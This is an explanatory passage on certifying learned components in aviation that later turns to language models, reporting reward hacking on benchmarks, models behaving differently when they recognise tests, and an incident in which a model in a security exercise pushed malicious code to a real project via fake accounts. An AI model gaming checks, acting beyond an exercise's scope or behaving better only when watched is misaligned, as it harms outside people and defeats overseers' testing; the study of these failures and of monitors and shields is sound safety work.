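| A trace between each requirement and the code | The line-fitting requirement leads to the line-fitting routine | Each output can depend on nearly all of the 2,290 numbers |
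| Structural coverage by requirements-based tests | Shows which decisions the tests missed | A single image may satisfy the criterion |

Without a trace linking weights to requirements, a reviewer can't tell which requirement a weight of −0.37 serves, or remove it because it serves none. Ribeiro, who works on aircraft control at Delft University of Technology, similarly argues that in deep reinforcement learning the combination of weights determines the action, and the individual weights explain little.

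Engineers can still meet other objectives by writing requirements for the network as a whole, testing it against them, tracking versions and repeating the tests on the flight computer.

To fill the gap below the network, Paul and colleagues require the training data to include every known natural variation that can affect the output in foreseeable conditions. Their own data would not meet this requirement for a real aircraft, because all the images come from a simulator and show one runway from a camera on the right wing of one type of aircraft. The network's mean squared error was 15.7 on night images, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in other light.

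Paul and colleagues' requirement for the network itself is that it compute the angle to the centreline. The requirement does not specify how accurate the angle must be, so a tester cannot decide whether an answer is close enough. It also omits the distance from the centreline. They offer these requirements as illustrations, and a real applicant would have to fill in the missing parts.

Reinforcement learning would need a different substitute because the learner produces its own data by acting, usually in a simulator. A requirement on the data would have to become a requirement on the simulator, the reward and the exploration. Testing is also harder because nobody knows the correct action for many states, whereas each runway image has a correct angle.

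### Adapting the existing objectives

One option is to keep DO-178C and work out which objectives need replacing. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) surveys adaptive and intelligent algorithms for NASA and identifies the certification gaps for each. It starts from the principle that engineers must completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates.

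Frozen policies and online learners can violate different halves of this principle. Engineers can verify a frozen policy before it operates, but often can't specify its behaviour completely. An online learner such as an adaptive flight controller may have a clear specification, since it has to make the aircraft follow the pilot's commands, but its weights keep changing after verification.

Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) tried to apply the existing objectives to adaptive systems in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study for the FAA. NASA's Langley Research Center first studied the technology, and Honeywell then looked at certification. The Honeywell team judged that adaptive systems differ so much that a general answer would be extremely difficult, so it chose one adaptive controller as an example and assessed how adaptation affects every objective in DO-178C. It also proposed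 extra objectives for the whole system, because the software objectives alone might not allow adequate verification.

The lane-keeping controller in the last section shows why both levels matter. The learner may change the correction factor k, but the program keeps it between 0.5 and 1.5. A programmer wrote the update rule and the limits by hand, so they can have low-level requirements, traces and coverage like any other code. Following DO-178C can therefore show that k stays within its limits. A separate argument about the car must show that any sequence of k values within those limits brings the car back to the centre of the lane.

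This works because engineers know what k means, whereas they usually can't say which ranges are safe for the thousands of weights in a large network. A hand-built adaptive controller may therefore fit the existing objectives better than a frozen deep network, even though the controller changes in flight.

### Arguing that a system is safe

Rushby favours a safety case, which consists of claims about the system, evidence, and an argument that the evidence supports the claims. The committee that wrote DO-178C decided which activities were enough, but the standard leaves that argument mostly unstated. A safety case has to state the argument, so applicants can use new kinds of evidence as long as they explain why it is relevant.

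For the gearbox, one claim could be that the controller never shifts down in first gear. The evidence is the program's check of all 341 first-gear states. The argument then has to connect that check with the car on the road:

- the policy is frozen and always takes the highest-valued action
- the table in the car is the table that the program checked
- the gear sensor reports the right gear.

If the car still used the ε-greedy rule, the first premise would be false and the claim would fail, even though the check of the table was correct. Writing the premises down makes such a mistake easier to find. But the applicant writes the case and wants it to succeed, so someone else has to look for premises that are false or missing.

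*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing method for building safety cases for machine learning, to reinforcement learning. Its example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding. The developers build the safety argument iteratively instead of writing it once at the end, which seems sensible for a policy they may retrain many times.

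### Overarching Properties

The FAA and NASA are considering a more structured version of this idea as a basis for approving software that existing standards can't handle. Instead of dozens of objectives, an applicant has to show that a product has three Overarching Properties, which NASA's Michael Holloway defined in 2019:

- **Intent.** The defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
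- **Correctness.** The implementation does what the definition says, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity.** Any part of the implementation that the definition doesn't require has no unacceptable impact.

Intent is close to validation, and correctness is close to verification. Innocuity covers parts of the system that aren't required. For example, if the code for an engine warning light contains a leftover test routine, the applicant has to show that the routine is harmless.

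Paul and colleagues wrote an argument for each property. For intent, the requirements and training data have to match the conditions in which the aircraft will operate. For correctness, engineers have to test the network on data the developers never used, once after training and again on the flight computer or a suitable stand-in. The rest of the aircraft's software could still follow DO-178C.

Innocuity is the hardest property to show, because nobody can identify which parts of a network its requirements don't need. In Paul and colleagues' approach, engineers instead identify every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, then show that a requirement addresses each one, either in the component or further downstream. If they succeed, no part of the network can cause an unacceptable outcome, whatever its purpose.

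The conclusion follows only if the list of failures is complete. In a footnote, Paul and colleagues concede that this is hard to prove mathematically for non-deterministic systems in the real world. Some members of the team had earlier studied adaptive stress testing as a source of evidence for Overarching Properties. Directed searches of this kind can find more failures, but they can't show that the list is complete.

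#### What happens to a wrong answer

An input filter rejects images that differ too much from the training data. This prevents some wrong outputs, but a network that receives no image produces no output, and Paul and colleagues also classify the loss of all three outputs as catastrophic. Snow on the runway could cause images from all three cameras to be rejected at once. A stricter filter therefore makes wrong steering less likely but loss of steering more likely.

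The filter also can't catch a wrong output for a normal-looking image. Since the network can't detect this either, Paul and colleagues rely on the flight management system, which must announce a failure if all three sets of estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. At ten cycles a second, an aircraft rolling at 60 metres per second would travel 60 metres before the announcement.

The rule doesn't cover the case where two networks agree on a wrong answer, which is plausible if they learned from the same images. It also doesn't say what the aircraft should do after the announcement, although one version of the system has no pilot to hear it. Paul and colleagues call the redundancy a simple, notional example. It is useful because it moves the problem from the networks to a rule for comparing three numbers, which engineers can write, trace and test even if they can't do this for the networks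 that produce the numbers.

### NASA's list of evidence

*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) sets out what evidence a regulator might ask for. This NASA report was meant to inform the FAA and the industry groups that write standards. Evidence about the component has to show that the component contributes correctly to the aircraft's functions and doesn't contribute to aircraft failures. Evidence about the model has to show that the network handles new and disturbed inputs, and that the data are representative, relevant, complete and accurate.

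The report calls for evidence from every stage of development, beginning with the requirements and the choice of algorithm. Engineers have to measure performance during development, on the finished model, and again after converting the model into the program that will run on the aircraft. The last measurement is necessary because conversion can change the model's outputs, for instance if the flight computer stores the weights with fewer digits. The report also calls for traceability, but only "where applicable".

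Agogino and colleagues don't say how much of this evidence is sufficient for a given level of risk, so an applicant could use the list to plan the work but not to tell when it is finished. Their report mainly covers supervised networks that stay fixed in service, and it explicitly excludes reinforcement learning. A network later retrained on data from service counts as a new static model that replaces the old one.

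Formal proofs can supply some of the evidence. In EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023), engineers applied formal methods to a network that supports ground maintenance by estimating how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. They checked the network's stability and robustness, and whether it behaved as intended. The project concluded that the tools still had to scale better.

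### Licensing a program like a pilot

Licensing a learned component as pilots are licensed would avoid the problem of low-level requirements, since licensing a pilot doesn't require tracing their decisions to individual brain cells. Goodloe was doubtful because nobody knows what could replace a human candidate's maturity and apprenticeship.

An examiner can test a pilot in a few dozen situations and assume the pilot will cope with similar ones, but learned policies don't reliably justify this assumption. KataGo, for example, would pass any ordinary examination in Go, yet it loses to a trick that a beginner can learn to counter. A licence also covers only one pilot, whereas an airline could install the same policy in a thousand aircraft, which would then all share its faults.

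It is easier to have a learned component work under supervision, like an apprentice, than to show that it is ready to work alone. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case, describes an operational trial in which a frozen policy recommends clearances from live radar and flight-plan data, and a human controller decides whether to issue them. A second network estimates the future reward from the current situation, and the trial uses this estimate as a sign of confidence. The estimate isn't an independent check, because it comes from the same training. If the simulator left out a kind of traffic conflict, both networks could be wrong about it.

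### The rules at the end of 2026

The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024 but had no finished method for assuring AI. An advisory committee had recommended in 2022 that the agency begin work on this, according to Pham (2024), in *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* reports seven guiding principles. One is to use existing civil aviation processes, and another is to distinguish systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service.

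Paul and colleagues' mixed approach uses the usual process for the aircraft and its ordinary software, and a new one for the network. This suggests how to reconcile the use of existing processes with the FAA's *Technical Discipline*, a web page on machine learning which states that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA report published in June, recommends developing new standards and certification processes specifically for AI. It also examines run-time guards and plans for handling component failures. The work behind it ended in September 2024. FAA technical reports of this kind inform the agency's decisions but are not FAA policy, according to the notice in Paul and colleagues' report.

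#### Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further towards binding rules. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) distinguishes AI that assists people (Level 1), AI that makes decisions under human oversight (Level 2), and advanced automation with little or no human intervention (Level 3). Its first proposed rules, published in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act, cover Levels 1 and 2.

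The proposal applies to supervised and unsupervised learning, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA will extend it to reinforcement learning later. A summary on a drone website, 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, adds that the proposal excludes online learning and systems whose failure could be catastrophic. The runway network would fall outside the rules because its failure could be catastrophic. NASA's runway adviser would probably be at Level 1 because it only makes recommendations, but the proposal wouldn't cover it either, since it learned through reinforcement learning.

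As of September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to public comments on the proposal, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal would adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

EASA released a draft of the third issue of its concept paper in June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds guidance on reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems. A concept paper sets out the agency's thinking and has no legal force.

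*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post, summarises the draft's opening chapters. EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system. Since engineers can't trace behaviour to low-level requirements, they must describe exactly the conditions the system can handle, as a "proxy" for traceability. This is a weaker link because a trace shows why a piece of code is there, while the description shows only that an input was among those the system should handle. The runway network can still give a wrong answer to an image well inside its declared conditions.

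The draft also proposes that EASA could lower a system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Conventional certification considers only the effects of a system's failures, so it might reject a system that prevents ten accidents for every one it causes. But if only the total number of accidents counted, the system would be accepted even if a better design could have avoided the accidents it causes. EASA's one-step limit is a compromise between these approaches.

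EASA's paper for Asian and Pacific regulators also discusses AI-based tools used in safety work. Such a tool may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. For example, an AI program that searches for a proof could avoid the need for approval if separate software checks the proof. If engineers accept the answer "proved" without that check, the program would need qualification in proportion to the risk.

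#### The industry standard

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, set up a joint committee in 2019 to produce a guideline for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. Drafts have concentrated on supervised models that stop learning before they enter service, so the guideline would give little direct help with reinforcement learning or online learning.

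#### No certified example

No civil aviation regulator appears to have certified a component trained by reinforcement learning for a safety-critical function. The European rules are still a proposal and do not cover reinforcement learning, so an applicant would have to negotiate the acceptable evidence case by case.

The nearest precedent is probably ACAS X, the collision avoidance system for airliners, for which the FAA has issued an equipment standard. As with ACAS Xu, its designers computed the advice in advance from an environment model, without trial and error, and stored it in a table. Engineers can check any entry in the table and get the same values by recalculating from the same model. They can't check or reproduce a deep policy in these ways.

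### Experiments without certification

Researchers can fly a learned policy long before anyone could certify it. In May 2025, a team from the US Naval Research Laboratory used a neural network to control an Astrobee, a free-flying NASA robot, aboard the International Space Station. The team had trained the network in simulation through reinforcement learning, and it replaced the robot's usual controller for position and orientation. The test showed that a policy trained on the ground could work in orbit.

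Permission for such a test requires much less evidence about the policy. An Astrobee is a cube about 32 centimetres wide that moves by blowing air, so a bad decision can do only limited damage. The F/A-18 flights followed similar reasoning, since low speed and high altitude protected the aircraft even if the experimental controller failed. In both cases, the safety argument rests mainly on the test conditions, whereas certification for routine use has to cover conditions that nobody has arranged in advance.

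A successful experiment is also weak evidence of reliability. If a robot completes 20 independent manoeuvres without a failure, the formula for failure-free tests gives 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below 14%.

EASA's draft would let developers collect more evidence through "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real data before anyone relies on it. This suits the runway adviser, whose recommendations don't affect the wind. It works less well for a policy that steers the aircraft. If a pilot flies while the policy only computes what it would have done, the aircraft reaches only the states that the pilot's actions lead to. The policy's small errors never accumulate, so the test may miss states where the policy would perform badly.

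Regulators still need more research, some of it on measurement. The National Academies' 2025 report recommends research into better ways to test learned components, recognise inputs unlike the training data, and build safe systems around components that sometimes make mistakes. It also recommends that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers work together more closely.

Paul and colleagues raise more specific open questions: how to test whether a data set represents a complex environment, how to detect a model's failures while it is running, and how to assign failure probabilities to networks, as engineers do for sensors. A maker of pressure sensors can estimate a failure rate from years of service and use it in the hazard analysis of a new aircraft that operates in similar conditions. But a network's error rate depends on the inputs it receives, so a rate measured at one airport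 may be wrong at another.

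## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model is also a policy, but it outputs text instead of gears or steering angles. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. They then use reinforcement learning to make its answers earn more reward, which may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Many models also use tools to run commands, browse the web and send messages. The weights normally stay fixed between releases, so a deployed model is a frozen policy. In principle, engineers could verify it like any other, but several of the methods described so far need something a language model doesn't provide.

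### States and actions made of text

The state is the whole text so far, including the instructions, the user's messages, tool results and the model's earlier output. The text consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each action adds one token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens, so testers can't cover a meaningful share of them.

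The text contains everything the policy can use, but it describes the environment poorly. It doesn't show what a user intends or whether a web page has changed since the model read it. When the text outgrows the model's context limit during a long task, the system replaces most of it with a summary, usually written by the model. The policy therefore writes part of its own state, and an error in the summary can affect every later decision.

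Most rules concern a whole tool call, such as a command to delete a file, rather than a single token. A call may take 50 tokens, so a verifier would have to follow the network through 50 consecutive decisions, or treat the finished call as one action and check it before the system carries it out. Models also usually pick tokens at random according to calculated probabilities, so even a very unlikely harmful call will probably occur if the model makes enough calls.

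A closed-loop proof needs a model of the environment, and nobody has one that predicts how people and the internet will respond to a message. Testers can use a second language model to simulate the environment, but its replies are guesses, and a proof based on those replies would be weak evidence about real people.

### What verifiers can prove about transformers

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Their main operation, attention, calculates a score for each earlier token by multiplying numbers that depend on the current token by numbers that depend on the earlier one. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, which the network uses to take a weighted average.

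Both steps are difficult for the verifiers described earlier. Once a verifier has fixed the sign of a ReLU's input, the ReLU is linear, so a finite number of splits removes all the error. But a product of two varying numbers stays curved however often the verifier splits their ranges. For x and y between 0 and 1, the best linear lower bounds on xy are 0 and x + y − 1. At x = y = 0.5, both bounds give 0, while the product is 0.25. Halving both ranges reduces the largest gap to 0.0625 but leaves the verifier with four cases instead of one. The verifier can still prove a property that holds by a clear margin, but it may need very many cases.

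*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) gives tighter bounds on these products. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, improve the bounds on softmax. Suppose attention averages the values 0, 1 and 2, and each score can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A verifier that bounds each weight separately gets a range of 0.155 to 0.576 for each and a lower bound of 0.155 × 1 + 0.155 × 2 ≈ 0.47 on the average. This bound is too low because it uses weights that add up to only 0.89 instead of 1. The true minimum is 0.64, which occurs when the score of the value 0 is 1 and the other two scores are 0.

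Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi proved that the minimum always lies at a corner of the box of possible scores. With 1,000 tokens, the box has 2^1000 corners, but after sorting the values, a verifier needs to check only about 1,000 of them. No method that uses only the ranges of the scores can give a tighter bound.

They tested the method on attention models that classify small images, such as handwritten digits. Language models are much larger. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the software-testing library Hypothesis, calls a model with a few billion parameters very small by current standards, yet far too large for verifiers to handle usefully. A model with three billion parameters is about 230,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network. The survey by Marzari and colleagues lists one method for transformers, which covers only single decisions and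 isn't ready for use on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

Even with a larger verifier, someone would still have to specify what to prove. The usual choice is robustness, which for a language model could mean that small changes to the numbers representing a word never change the next token. Such a proof wouldn't show that the resulting text is true, or that the tool call it forms is harmless.

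### Passing the check without doing the task

Developers like automatic checks because a program can apply them millions of times. But a check used as a reward doesn't fully specify the task. Suppose a model has to write a function that adds two numbers, and the reward is 1 if the function returns 5 for (2, 3) and 14 for (10, 4). The model can earn the full reward by writing a function that can't add and only returns stored answers for these two inputs, which researchers call reward hacking.

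*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often language models violate written instructions to pass tests that contradict them. For example, the instructions for a programming task might ask for a sum while the test expects 2 + 3 to be 6. No solution that follows the instructions can pass, so every pass counts as a violation. On one version of the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed about three quarters of the tasks.

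The rate of reward hacking depends heavily on the task. The independent evaluator METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had exploited the scoring in about 30% of runs on one set of research-engineering tasks, but in fewer than 1% on a larger set of other tasks. METR suggested that the rates differed because the model could see the scoring code in the first set. A reward-hacking rate therefore applies only to the kinds of tasks tested, just as the runway adviser's error rate applies only to the wind conditions tested.

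### Tests that a model can recognise

Statistical testing assumes that the tests are a representative sample of normal use. This assumption can fail if a language model's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of runs that look like normal use and never in runs that look like tests. If 95% of the test runs look like tests to the model, testers will measure a failure rate of 0.5%. If all of them do, testers will measure zero, however many runs they carry out. The policy is the same in testing and in use, but the tests sample states that don't represent normal use.

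The best evidence comes from a July 2026 security exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, the model described the maintainer as a simulated "persona". No harm resulted.

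Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident for the institute with simulated tools. They stopped the run just before the model submitted the code, added to the summary evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue. In separate copies of the run, they asked the model directly about the situation. After about four additions, it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would do harm. When allowed to continue with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

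Questioning a model is therefore a poor substitute for testing what it does. A question and a task are different inputs to the same network, and good behaviour on one doesn't imply good behaviour on the other. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it didn't try, the main reason stated in its written reasoning.

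| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
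| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's newer models (Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5) did far better than Mythos 5, but their reasoning also much more often included the idea that the exercise might be testing their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend). That idea appeared in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to normal use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether training or test recognition explains the improvement.

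A model that recognises a test might also attack more readily because it treats its targets as fictional, in which case the 32% overstates the danger in real use. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated. But the attacks still broke the instructions of the exercise, and the July incident shows that a model can treat a real person as fictional.

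Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have an attack rate of zero in the table, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was out of bounds, while GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to be difficult, so its rate could rise where attacking is easier. This comparison relies on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what determined their behaviour. The researchers suspect that training which favours completing tasks contributed to the attacks, but they describe their evidence as indirect.

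Testers can be wrong about the environment as well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude was told during an outside partner's exercise that it had no internet access, although a configuration error had connected it. Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. In van Wesel and Goodloe's terms, a false environment assumption undermined the test. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

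### The case for guaranteed safe AI

If testing is inconclusive, one response is to demand proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending closed-loop verification to AI in general. The design has three parts: a world model, which is an environment model of everything relevant the AI could affect; a safety specification, written in terms of that model; and a verifier, which proves that the specification holds or calculates a limit on the probability of a violation.

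Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide enough assurance for very capable systems. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. Attackers may always be better than testers at finding dangerous inputs. The researchers compare the situation with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

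Under the proposal, the verifier can check each plan the AI produces before anyone acts on it and reject those it can't prove safe, so nobody has to understand the weights. The world model doesn't have to predict everything exactly either. If nobody can predict how a person will react, the model can include a set of possible reactions, and the verifier then has to prove the plan safe for all of them. The proof for the braking car handled uncertain brakes in the same way.

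The world model may still be wrong. If the probability of an error is at most ε per step, a plan of n steps that the verifier has proved safe is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

With ε = 0.001, this is 99% for ten steps but only 37% for 1,000. Guarantees for short periods are therefore much easier to defend, and the system can stop or switch to a safe mode if the verifier hasn't approved the next period in time. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every safety argument relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so others can examine them.

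### What the world model would have to contain

Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the world model matches reality. A related proposal would require proof that every sequence a DNA synthesis machine makes is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds compares this to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes another critic's example, NASA's Perseverance rover. Engineers had a formal guarantee that the lander's software would run as designed, but no proof of a safe landing on Mars.

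The reply in defence of the proposal is that a model can be true without being precise. A claim that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be correct even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. A run-time monitor with a cautious backup can also limit the harm if the model is wrong.

This answers the objection for systems such as power grids, where engineers know limits on the important quantities and have a safe backup. It is less convincing for a model that talks to people. If the set of possible reactions to a message includes everything a person could do, some will be harmful and the verifier will have to reject every message. If the set is smaller, someone has to justify what it leaves out. The specification raises the same difficulty, since Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a rule against "harmful" advice would need a very detailed world model.

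They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, an accurate enough world model must be possible. But a safety proof has to cover every route that could do harm, whereas a dangerous plan needs only one route that works.

The largest attempt to put the idea into practice, the Safeguarded AI programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has since changed direction. It began under Dalrymple in 2024 and aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so paying a team to train specialised ones no longer made sense. In the revised programme plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann, now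 the programme's director, moves the £18 million intended for that work into tools for modelling and proof, and judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

The programme now aims to help AI agents produce formally verified software, hardware and control systems, starting with cybersecurity. Neither document says that the original plan was technically impossible. But proving that software is correct requires a much smaller world model than proving that an AI system is safe, so the new aim avoids much of the critics' objection.

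### Outputs and actions that a program can check

A program can check some of a language model's outputs exactly, even though nobody can verify the model itself. The clearest example is a formal proof written in Lean, where a small trusted program called the kernel checks every step. The result doesn't depend on how the model found the proof, whether it recognised that it was being tested, or what reward it received. Dalrymple and colleagues note that such a checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code.

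A proof can also replace tests as the source of reward. The function that stores the answers for (2, 3) and (10, 4) passes two tests, but there is no valid proof that it adds every pair of numbers. ARIA therefore expects feedback from a proof-checking kernel to be much harder to exploit than feedback from a set of tests.

The theorem still has to state what the user wants. Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the kernel will accept a proof that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. As AI produces more proofs, Ammann expects that people will mainly need to trust the specifications and assumptions, and will have to examine them carefully.

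Permission rules on tool calls are exact because they apply to separate fields in each call. A call to a payment tool has fields for the amount and the recipient, so an ordinary program can check them against a limit and a list of permitted recipients before any money moves. This program is a shield, like the gearbox monitor that blocks illegal shifts. A limit of £50 per payment doesn't restrict the total, but adding a limit of 20 payments a day caps the daily loss at £1,000, whatever text the model has read or written. Engineers can verify the program by conventional means, but they also have to show that the model has no other way to make a payment.

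Such a rule could have contained the July incident. Blocking all outside connections from the test network would have kept the malicious code from reaching the maintainer, regardless of the model's reasoning about who was real. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in these tests, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. However, an assistant that contributes to software projects needs an outside connection. A permission rule can limit which projects it sends code to, but no field in the tool call shows whether the code is malicious.
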